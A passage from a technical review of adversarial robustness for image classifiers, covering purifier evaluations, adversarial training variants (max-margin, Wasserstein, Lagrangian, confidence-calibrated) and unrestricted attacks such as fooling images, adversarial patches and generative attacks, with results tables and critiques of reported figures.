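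Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks such as BPDA. No independent re-evaluation of it seems to have been published. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of defences that, like ZeroPur, optimise something when the input arrives. None significantly improved on an ordinary fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying model.

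### Testing purifiers since 2024

Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. An attack needs gradients through all of those steps, averaged over the noise. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers, were insufficient. It instead uses ordinary PGD with complete gradients and many noise samples per step. This attack needs no weight to balance objectives because it has only one, the loss on the purified image.

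DiffPure's score depends heavily on the attack. Liu and colleagues list it at 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives 42.2% under L∞ attacks that use 200 BPDA steps and average over 20 noise samples per step. The setups also differ, with accuracies on unaltered images of 89.0% and 92.5% respectively, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

*PurSAMERE* also proposes its own purifier and reports 67.9% for it under 200 steps of BPDA, without averaging over noise. Averaging would add nothing if the purifier has no randomness. But BPDA replaces the purifier's true gradient with an approximation, so an attack with exact gradients would be a harder test.

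*FlowPure* (2025) separates attackers who don't know about the purifier from those who know everything. Its deterministic version does best against unaware attackers, while the version that adds Gaussian noise is the one reported to outperform earlier purifiers against fully informed attackers. The paper also proposes using the method as a detector and reports nearly perfect detection of PGD examples. The attack that produced those examples ignored the detector, so this was the easiest of the tests Carlini and Wagner set out in 2017.

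*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies CLIP's internal representation of an image instead of the image's pixels. CLIP is a model that labels images by comparing them with text descriptions. The paper reports 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against a previous best of 71.7%. The evaluation used AutoAttack, which the paper describes as the strongest adaptive attack. But AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks, and it only partly broke two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with attacks designed for them. CLIPure changes the representation in a series of gradient steps, so an attack that leaves some of those steps out of its own gradient calculation could make the defence look much stronger than it is.

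## Adversarial training without a fixed budget

Standard adversarial training attacks every image with the same budget ε, although the nearest misclassified input may be only 0.25ε away from an ambiguous image and 3ε away from a clear one. The network is trained to answer correctly everywhere within ε of each image, but its answers farther away are not constrained.

Four defences build a different formulation into training. One uses minimal-perturbation attacks, two use penalised attacks, and the fourth keeps the fixed budget for the attack but changes the output the network is trained to give.

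### Enlarging each image's own distance

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, train a network to increase $d_\theta(x)$, the size of the smallest change that makes it misclassify $x$. Their max-margin adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{right}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} L(\theta, x, y)$$

where the sums run over the training images that the network currently gets right and wrong. An image drops out of the first sum once its distance reaches $d_{\max}$. Images that the network gets wrong have no distance to enlarge, so they receive ordinary training.

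The difficulty is that $d_\theta(x)$ is the solution of an optimisation problem whose condition depends on the parameters. Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest successful change, so that the right class's lead $g$ is 0 at $x + \delta^*$. If a parameter update raises the lead there by a small amount η, the attacker has to go further by about η divided by the slope of $g$. For L2 changes this gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, d_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x\, g(x+\delta^*)\|_2}$$

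In the linear classifier with lead $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$, the slope is 5. Changing the constant from −1 to 0 raises the lead at the minimal example from 0 to 1 and increases the input's distance to the boundary from 2 to 2.2. Training a network on minimal examples can therefore increase these distances. Ding and colleagues prove this for smooth losses and norms. Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but they draw the right conclusion from it. They also give a weaker result for networks made of linear pieces.

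Training at a fixed budget has no such guarantee when ε exceeds the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the lead at distance $t$ is $4 - 2t$, so the nearest error is at 2, and the budget is 3. The lowest lead within the budget is −2. An update could raise it to −1 and still move the nearest error closer, to 1.5, if the lead now falls faster at first and then flattens out. With a budget of 1, the lowest lead is 2, and raising it increases the distance at which the lead first drops to 2, which is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small ε and increasing it during training.

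Their own algorithm stores a distance for every image. It runs PGD with that distance as the budget, then searches along the line through the original image and the result for the point where the loss crosses zero. The distance from the original image to that point becomes the new stored distance. The network trains on the images found this way and on unaltered images, because without the unaltered images the loss became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

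The examples aren't quite minimal. The line search tries only one direction, so it may overshoot the true distance. It also uses a smoothed version of the lead, which reaches zero slightly before the true lead does. With ten classes, the right class may still be ahead at that point by up to $\log 9$, or about 2.2 logits.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different L∞ budgets, measured in brightness levels out of 255. Each image faced 320 PGD attacks, 10 run on the model itself and 310 transferred from 31 other models.

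| Training | No attack | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ε = 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed, ε = 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed, ε = 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| ε raised gradually to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
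| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

Training at ε = 24 from the start produced a network that did little better than guessing, and raising ε gradually mostly fixed this. Max-margin training did not have this problem with a $d_{\max}$ of 32, presumably because it never trains on changes much larger than an image's current distance.

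TRADES trains at a fixed budget, with separate terms in its objective for accuracy and robustness. Ding and colleagues say TRADES beats max-margin training at budgets below 12, but their table shows it ahead at 12 as well. Its average accuracy over unaltered images and all eight budgets they tested is also higher (30.5% against 29.4%). Choosing a distance for each image therefore helps, but no more than using a better loss at a fixed budget. The two could be combined.

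The clearest benefit was for difficult images. In an L2 experiment, Ding and colleagues used the DDN attack to measure how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary. After training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training.

All 320 attacks were versions of PGD, so they lacked the variety of AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack on 100 images found no errors that PGD had missed. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) later tested the L2 form of max-margin training. The max-margin network had 82.1% accuracy on unaltered images, against 78.6% for a network trained with a fixed L2 budget, and almost the same accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 1 (50.8% against 51.5%). On seven kinds of attack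 or distortion that neither network was trained on, it did slightly worse on average, at 45.2% against 47.7%.

Recent work still uses both of its ideas. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) groups max-margin training with TRADES and other methods that enlarge the distance to the boundary, separately from methods that only train on attacked images. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives each image its own budget without measuring its distance to the boundary. It ranks the images in a batch by the network's confidence and sets each budget from the rank, instead of using 8/255 for every image. It also softens the training labels.

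### Charging the attacker for moving the data

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits the average size of the changes across the dataset. The attacker may replace the data distribution $P_0$ with any distribution $P$ whose Wasserstein distance $W(P, P_0)$ is at most ρ. This distance is the smallest possible average of $\|x'-x\|_2^2$ when turning one distribution into the other by moving images from $x$ to $x'$ without changing their labels. With four images and ρ = 1, the attacker can move every image by 1, or move one image by 2 and leave the rest alone.

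Finding the worst such distribution is intractable for a neural network, so Sinha and colleagues drop the limit and charge a price γ per unit of transport cost. The attacker's problem then separates into one problem per image:

$$\max_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L] - \gamma W(P,P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma], \qquad \varphi_\gamma(x,y) = \max_{x'} \big\{L(\theta,x',y) - \gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}$$

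This is because the attacker is in effect choosing a plan for where each original image goes. $W$ is the smallest average squared distance among the plans that produce a given distribution, so choosing the best distribution amounts to choosing the best plan. A plan's value is the average of $L(\theta,x',y) - \gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$ over the original images, and where one image goes doesn't affect the term for another. The attacker therefore does best by solving each image's problem separately.

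The penalised problem also says something about the original one. If $W(P,P_0) \le \rho$, then $\gamma(\rho - W)$ is at least 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[L] - \gamma W(P,P_0) + \gamma\rho \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma]$$

Every price γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A duality theorem adds that the best of these bounds is exact:

$$\max_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[L] = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma]\big\}$$

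This is consistent with the earlier example of three candidate changes, in which the attacker had to pick one candidate and no weight on the raw loss could make a penalised attack return candidate B. Here the attacker can split an image, sending half its probability to A and half to C. The split has an average size of 1, the same as B, and an average loss of 2, which is better for the attacker than B's loss of 3 because the attacker in that example wanted a low loss. Splitting therefore lets the attacker reach average sizes that a weighted sum would otherwise skip.

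### When the penalty makes the attack easy

Computing $\varphi_\gamma$ is still an attack on a neural network, and in general gradient ascent may get stuck. A high price removes the problem if the network is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The second derivative of the loss is then at most $M$ in every direction. The penalty's second derivative is $2\gamma$, so that of the difference is at most $M - 2\gamma$. If γ is greater than $M/2$, this is negative everywhere, the objective is concave, and gradient ascent climbs to its only peak. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ against $M$, because they assume only that the cost has a second derivative of at least 1.)

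If the loss is $\sin x$, then $M = 1$. With the original input at 0 and γ = 1, the objective $\sin x - x^2$ has a single peak at about 0.45. With γ = 0.1, the highest peak is at about 1.31, but a search that starts in the wrong place would stop at a lower peak at −3.84.

The same condition keeps the attack small. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals $2\gamma(x'-x)$, so the change has length $\|\nabla_x L\| / 2\gamma$, which is less than $\|\nabla_x L\|/M$ when γ exceeds $M/2$. Training against larger changes requires a smaller γ, and below $M/2$ a single peak is no longer guaranteed. Sinha and colleagues say that their method then becomes a heuristic like the others.

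The guarantee also excludes networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their gradient jumps at zero, so no finite $M$ exists, and finding the worst change is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues use ELU units, which are similar but have a continuous gradient.

Each training iteration samples an image, alters it with 15 steps of gradient ascent on the penalised objective, and updates the parameters using the gradient at the altered image. Training this way takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. Liang and colleagues warn that an attack that stops far from the true maximum can move the parameters in a misleading direction. Concavity makes the update more reliable by reducing this risk.

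### The certificate and its limits

The upper bound above gives a certificate. With high probability, for every ρ at once,

$$\text{worst-case loss on new data} \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\gamma(x_i,y_i) + e_n$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ training images and $e_n$ allows for the difference between those images and new data. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the training attack. It also covers fixed-budget L2 attacks with $\varepsilon^2 \le \rho$, because moving every image by at most ε costs at most $\varepsilon^2$ on average.

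The certificate limits the average loss, which for cross-entropy also limits the error rate. When the model misclassifies an image, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A certified loss of 0.1 would therefore mean that no permitted attack could raise the error rate above about 14%.

Sinha and colleagues admit that $e_n$ may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their plots. A defender can avoid $e_n$ by computing the bound on the test images, but that bound doesn't apply to other images. Also, in Sinha and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the inner problem was concave for only 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may underestimate $\varphi_\gamma$, which can make the bound false.

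In that experiment they compared their network with three others, trained on one-step, repeated-step and PGD attacks with a matching L2 budget. All had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Under 15-step PGD attacks in both L2 and L∞, the network trained with the penalty was the most robust at small budgets but did worse than the others at large ones. The certificate is a more distinctive result than these scores, because 15 steps make a weak test and MNIST is an easy dataset.

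The Wasserstein approach is still active, for instance in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025). *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses the case that Sinha and colleagues left to heuristics, in which the penalty for moving inputs is low and the inner problem isn't concave. It shows that ordinary gradient ascent then generally violates cyclical monotonicity, a condition that every optimal transport plan satisfies. Under this condition, no exchange of destinations can lower the total transport cost. Suppose ascent moves two inputs of the same class from 0 to 5 and from 1 to 4. With squared distance as the cost, the total is 25 + 9 = 34. Moving 0 to 4 and 1 to 5 produces the same altered data, and so the same loss, but the total is only 32. The attack could therefore have done more damage at the same total cost. The paper tests two corrected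 methods on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, but doesn't try to build a state-of-the-art defence.

### Training with a Lagrangian attack

Azizmalayeri and Rohban also use a penalty, but they want resistance to kinds of attack that the network never saw in training. Their attack maximises

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\ell$ is the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, and the network trains on the results. Every image gets the same schedule for λ. The attack starts from slight random noise and takes only five steps. The weight on size rises from $0.1\lambda$ to about $0.63\lambda$, so the attack first looks for a high loss and then pulls the change back in, while the step size falls to about a sixth of its initial value.

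They chose a fixed weight over the Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest successful change, partly because that search is too slow for training. They also argue that minimal examples work poorly for training because other attacks go past the decision boundary. In a test on three CIFAR-10 classes, a network trained on Carlini–Wagner examples lost accuracy faster than three others as the L2 budget grew from 0.1 to 2. Results for max-margin training suggest that minimal examples don't always weaken a defence. That method also trains close to the boundary, and at an L2 budget of 1 its accuracy came within a point of fixed-budget training.

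The penalty is on the length of the change rather than its square. For the linear classifier, moving a distance $t$ raises the attacker's loss by $5t$ and costs $\lambda t$, so the attacker should keep moving indefinitely if λ is below 5 and not move at all if λ is above 5. With the squared cost that Sinha and colleagues use, the best length is 2.5 when γ = 1. A network's curvature can produce a definite length under either penalty, but where the loss is nearly linear, the number and size of the steps determine how far this attack goes.

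Their theoretical argument starts from the worst loss within an L2 budget ε. This loss increases with ε at a rate equal to the λ for which the penalised attack finds the same worst case. If λ is small, the worst loss changes little between neighbouring budgets, so an unfamiliar attack whose changes have nearly the same L2 size as the training attack's can do only slightly more damage. The argument covers only attacks of similar L2 size, and shifting or recolouring an image can produce a much larger L2 change.

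Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated this rate of increase for seven trained networks. Their own network had the lowest rate, 0.38, and the best average on unseen attacks. But the other networks fit the argument only loosely. The max-margin network had the highest rate, 1.65, and still beat a network trained at a fixed L∞ budget, which had a rate of 0.63.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained for the paper, most of them tuned to about 80% accuracy on unaltered images. The last column averages accuracy over five attacks (recolouring, small spatial shifts, elastic distortion, changes to JPEG coefficients, and altering ten pixels) as well as random noise and blurring.

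| Training | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Unseen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L∞ budget | 80.0% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 40.8% |
| Fixed L2 budget | 78.6% | 45.6% | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| Max-margin, L2 | 82.1% | 47.7% | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| DDN examples, L2 | 72.2% | 42.4% | 46.3% | 36.1% |
| Perceptual | 80.3% | 43.2% | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Lagrangian | 80.4% | 48.1% | 54.2% | 55.4% |

Perceptual training is the most similar method. Its attack also uses a penalty, but the penalty is on LPIPS, the measure of how different two images look. Azizmalayeri and Rohban found that replacing LPIPS with L2 length improved the results. Their explanation is that changes to the background barely affect LPIPS, so attacks that use it concentrate there.

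Noise and blurring aren't attacks, since nobody optimises them against the network. If we leave them out of the average, the Lagrangian network scores 54.5% and the perceptual one 50.2%, so the Lagrangian network's lead shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.2. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its lead across all unseen attacks and distortions was 3.2 points.

Part of the benefit may come from the penalty making large changes to images that the network classifies correctly with confidence, and almost none to those it confidently gets wrong. To test this, Azizmalayeri and Rohban ran ordinary PGD training with four budget levels chosen by confidence. The unseen average rose from 40.8% to 44.5% for L∞ but only from 47.7% to 48.6% for L2, so most of the Lagrangian network's advantage remains unexplained.

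The accuracies for the two standard norms come from 40-step PGD and are probably too high. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban replaced the sign of the gradient with the scaled gradient, L∞ accuracy for the network trained with a fixed L2 budget fell from 45.6% to 43.1% at 8/255, and from 18.0% to 10.6% at 16/255. The Lagrangian network kept only 1.5% accuracy under a perceptual attack with a budget of 0.5. This is weak evidence against it, because Liang and colleagues found this budget far too large to distinguish between defences.

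### Lowering confidence with distance

Ordinary adversarial training asks for a confident right answer everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ask the network to become less sure as the change grows, so that the system can reject doubtful inputs. With $K$ classes, the target for an image changed by δ is

$$w(\delta)\cdot\text{(right label)} + \big(1-w(\delta)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}$$

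With ten classes, the right class should have a probability of 64% after a change of 5% of ε, 41% after 10% and barely more than 10% after half of ε. From ε onwards, all classes should be equally likely. Stutz and colleagues hope that the network extends this pattern to larger changes and to other norms, since being unsure makes more sense far from the data than giving a confident label.

Half of each batch stays unaltered. On the other half, the attack looks for the most confident wrong answer within the budget:

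$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{k\ne y}\; F_k(x+\delta)$$

where $F_k$ is the probability of class $k$.

Lower confidence also removes a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. If images of two classes lie exactly ε apart, the ε-ball around each image contains the other, so training assigns both labels to the same point. Stutz and colleagues prove for a two-point example that the best possible classifier under ordinary adversarial training gets the rarer class wrong, with or without unaltered images in the batch. Their method has zero error in the same example because it does not train towards any particular label at distance ε.

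After training, they set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified unaltered images. An attack succeeds only if the network gives a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. At a minimal adversarial example, the correct class ties with another class for the highest probability, so no class can have a probability above 0.5. The system rejects every such example, so a test with exact minimal-perturbation attacks would have found no successes, even if slightly larger perturbations could defeat the defence.

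A standard fixed-budget attack can fail as well, because cross-entropy depends only on the right class's probability. The loss is higher when the right class has a probability of 0.01 and the nine others have 0.11 each than when the right class has 0.20 and a single wrong class has 0.70. The system rejects the first input but accepts the second, which is a confident error. An evaluation therefore has to maximise confidence in a wrong class.

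Stutz and colleagues did this with a modified PGD that keeps only steps that improve the objective. They needed up to 1,000 steps, whereas 200 were enough for ordinary adversarial training. They also added several attacks that don't use gradients. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. The attacked columns count errors among the images for which an attacker can get past the threshold with any label. Every defence could reject images.

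| Training | Unaltered, no rejection | L∞, 0.03 | L∞, 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 24 | L0, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Fixed budget, half attacked | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TRADES | 15.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

Only the attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03 resemble those used in training. On these, confidence-calibrated training did worse than both other defences. Doubling the L∞ budget broke it almost completely, but its robustness seems to have carried over well to attacks in other norms. TRADES used a much larger network, which may account for some of its advantage.

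However, the reported L2 error of 52.2% can't be right. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 0.03 is an L2 change of $0.03\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.66. Every change allowed in the L∞ column at 0.03 is therefore allowed in the L2 column too. About 89% of the unaltered images pass the threshold with the right label, so the 68.4% error under L∞ means that attacks produced confident errors on at least 61% of all images. The true L2 error must also be at least 61%. On SVHN, the same reasoning raises the L2 error from a reported 29.0% to at least about 38%. The L2 attacks missed errors that the L∞ attacks found, and may well have missed others.

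The most likely reason is that the method trains the network to give flat, uncertain predictions away from the data, which gives gradient attacks little gradient to follow. The results on SVHN fit this explanation. The best single run of any attack gave 23.6% error under L∞, while combining 84 runs gave 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues read the larger gap for their defence as a sign that it is harder to attack. But the gap also means that the attacks had not converged, and more runs might have raised the 39.1%.

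*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) agrees that confidence-calibrated training rejects unseen attacks more precisely, but finds a mismatch between training and deployment. Training calibrates the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown at deployment, so the system thresholds the highest probability instead. When an input is misclassified, the highest probability belongs to a different class and may not be calibrated. The paper trains an extra output to estimate the true class's probability, and this output can be added to confidence-calibrated training.

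### What the methods give up

Three of the four methods have CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of about 8/255, and each can be compared with a network trained at a fixed L∞ budget in the same study.

| Method | No attack: method | No attack: fixed budget | Under attack: method | Under attack: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 32 | 84.4% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Lagrangian | 80.4% | 80.0% | 48.1% | 53.4% |
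| Confidence-calibrated | 89.9% | 83.4% | 31.6% | 37.3% |

The rows aren't comparable, because the networks and attacks differ and the last row's accuracy under attack allows for rejection. Within its row, max-margin training loses almost nothing at the standard budget. Confidence-calibrated training loses about six points of robustness and gains about as much ordinary accuracy, if the attacks on it were strong enough. The transport penalty restricts the defender in other ways, since its certificate requires a smooth network and small changes.

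The choice of norm may explain the five-point loss in the Lagrangian row better than the penalty does. The Lagrangian attack measures changes in L2, but the comparison network in this table was trained on L∞ attacks. The Lagrangian-trained network did better than the network trained at a fixed L2 budget on unaltered images, on attacks under both standard norms and on unseen attacks.

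## Attacks with no limit on the size of the change

An attack with no penalty on the size of the change can succeed by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. The classifier's score for "dog" falls, which counts as an error under the attack's objective even though "cat" is now the right answer. A small perturbation budget prevents this, because an image that barely differs from a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Without a budget, the attacker needs some other condition to ensure that the model's answer is wrong.

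### Images that show nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for images in which a person recognises nothing in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms, which alter a set of images at random and keep the ones that score highest. Networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet classified the resulting images with 99.99% confidence, for instance labelling static as a lion. The paper calls these fooling images.

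The search maximises the probability of a class over all valid images. It has no original image, so there is no change to measure. The unpenalised attack on the linear classifier was similar, since it ended at the corner $(-4, -4)$ wherever it started.

None of the available labels is right for an image of static, so a classifier that must pick one will be wrong. High confidence makes this more worrying, because users get no warning of the error. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget doesn't address this, because it only covers images close to the training photographs, and static is far from all of them. The system needs a way to decline to answer.

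### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let the attacker change pixels freely, but only inside a small region. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the image $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale. For a target class $q$, the attack solves

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(q \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

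The average runs over random images, transformations and locations, so the same patch has to work on scenes the attacker has never seen. An attacker can print the patch as a sticker or publish it for others to print.

A patch of 32×32 pixels covers 2% of a 224×224 image and contains 3,072 colour values. Changing each value by 0.5 gives an L2 change of about 28, while the usual L2 budget on ImageNet is 3. A patch attack does limit the number of pixels changed (the L0 size), but it also requires those pixels to be next to each other.

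In one demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When a sticker of the patch was placed next to the banana, the network answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers much less often. The control matters because a picture of a toaster would arguably make "toaster" a fair answer. They suggest that the patch works because classifiers learn to name the most striking object in an image, and that the patch is more striking than any real object.

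Brown and colleagues tested patches of different sizes on 400 random images per size. A patch that has to work on an unfamiliar network, in any scene and at any location, must be much larger than a change made for one image. For comparison, other researchers had fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, or 0.1% of the image. The printed patch also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

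The patch also remained effective when it was kept close to a tie-dye pattern to disguise it. This constraint again limits the size of the change, but the change is measured from a pattern the attacker chooses.

### Pictures that keep their meaning

Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original image as well. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) gives their definition. If $o(x)$ is the true label of an image and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images under consideration, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

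$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ here stands for the classifier's label. A genuine photograph of a cat that the classifier calls a cat isn't in this set, which solves the problem of the swapped photograph. But a program can't compute $o(x)$.

Song and colleagues therefore used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $c$ into a picture of that class. The attack fixes $c$ and searches over $z$ for a picture that the classifier doesn't label $c$. This is an unpenalised attack whose variables are the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. Classifiers with adversarial training or certified defences mislabelled the resulting images of digits, house numbers and faces. The certificates still hold, because they cover only images within a set distance of a given one.

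The generator may also make mistakes, and the search will find those too. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 generated pictures show the wrong class. If the classifier labels those 10 correctly but gets 10 of the others wrong, half of its apparent errors are actually the generator's. Song and colleagues therefore had people check the labels of their images.

Most recent attacks use diffusion models as generators. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) reports that earlier generators produced poor-quality images because their training was unstable. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several diffusion-based attacks, including DiffAttack, which converts an existing image into the diffusion model's internal representation and alters it there, and AdvDiff, which uses the classifier's gradient to steer the generation of a new image. The paper adds that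 these attacks can be less effective than query-based ones when the attacker sees only the target model's answers. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) replaces the reference image with a written description that the result must match.

Unrestricted attacks still face a conflict between causing an error and staying close to the original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack success as conflicting goals and handles them in two separate stages. Some diffusion attacks even set a perturbation budget, but apply it to the internal representation instead of the pixels.

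Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether people notice the alterations. They attacked a ResNet-50, adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255, with three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. They asked 346 participants to rate real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images |
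|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two ratings differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest difference was 1.1. The attack that fooled the classifier most often also produced the most obvious changes, and the one that fooled it least often produced the least obvious. SemAdv only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, but its images looked more natural than those from two of the three diffusion attacks.

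The classifier may have made the attacks look worse, because fooling a robust network can require larger changes. The participants also knew they were looking for altered images. Looking unaltered is a stricter condition than keeping the same meaning, since an image of a lizard with odd red colouring still shows a lizard.

### A learned measure of similarity

Another option is to keep the budget but measure the change in a way that is closer to human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS for this. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scaled activations that an image produces inside a network, the condition becomes

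$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

A slight change of colour across the whole image can be large in every ordinary norm and still satisfy this condition. The paper argues that the permitted set closely approximates the set of all changes people can't see, and that training against it protects a network from kinds of attack not used in training. Azizmalayeri and Rohban's tests support the second claim, although their own L2 method did even better.

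However, the fixed-budget formulation was convenient because its condition was convex, whereas the condition here involves a neural network again. That network's output can also fail to match what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the best measures of similarity rely on deep networks, even though such measures are partly meant to test how robust deep networks are.

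### What limits real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues mainly argue that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes tiny. They distinguish five constraints and look for a realistic case of each.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes that nobody can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any change that keeps its content | illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
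| Non-suspicious input | anything that seems real to a person | a disguise that has to get past both a camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | anything that delivers the attacker's content | spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row is the closest match to the small-norm attacks that well over fifty papers on defences had studied. In the second row, viewers of the boxing match will readily accept a cropped picture. The papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but such an attacker could instead knock the sign down or cover it with a bag.

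Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier, because it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker would need about 8 attempts on average against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, compared with 21 against their ordinary network.

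They then attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Their attack changed the background freely but left the digit and every pixel within a distance of 2 from its bright parts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still readable. Drawing random straight lines across the image, which requires no knowledge of the network, fooled it after a median of only six attempts.

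There is still a good reason to limit the size of the change, and part of it comes from the same paper. People have labelled only the test images, so a program usually can't check a model's answer to a new image. Keeping the norm of the change small solves this, because any image close enough to a labelled one should have the same label. Evaluators can then test a model on millions of new images without anyone having to label them.

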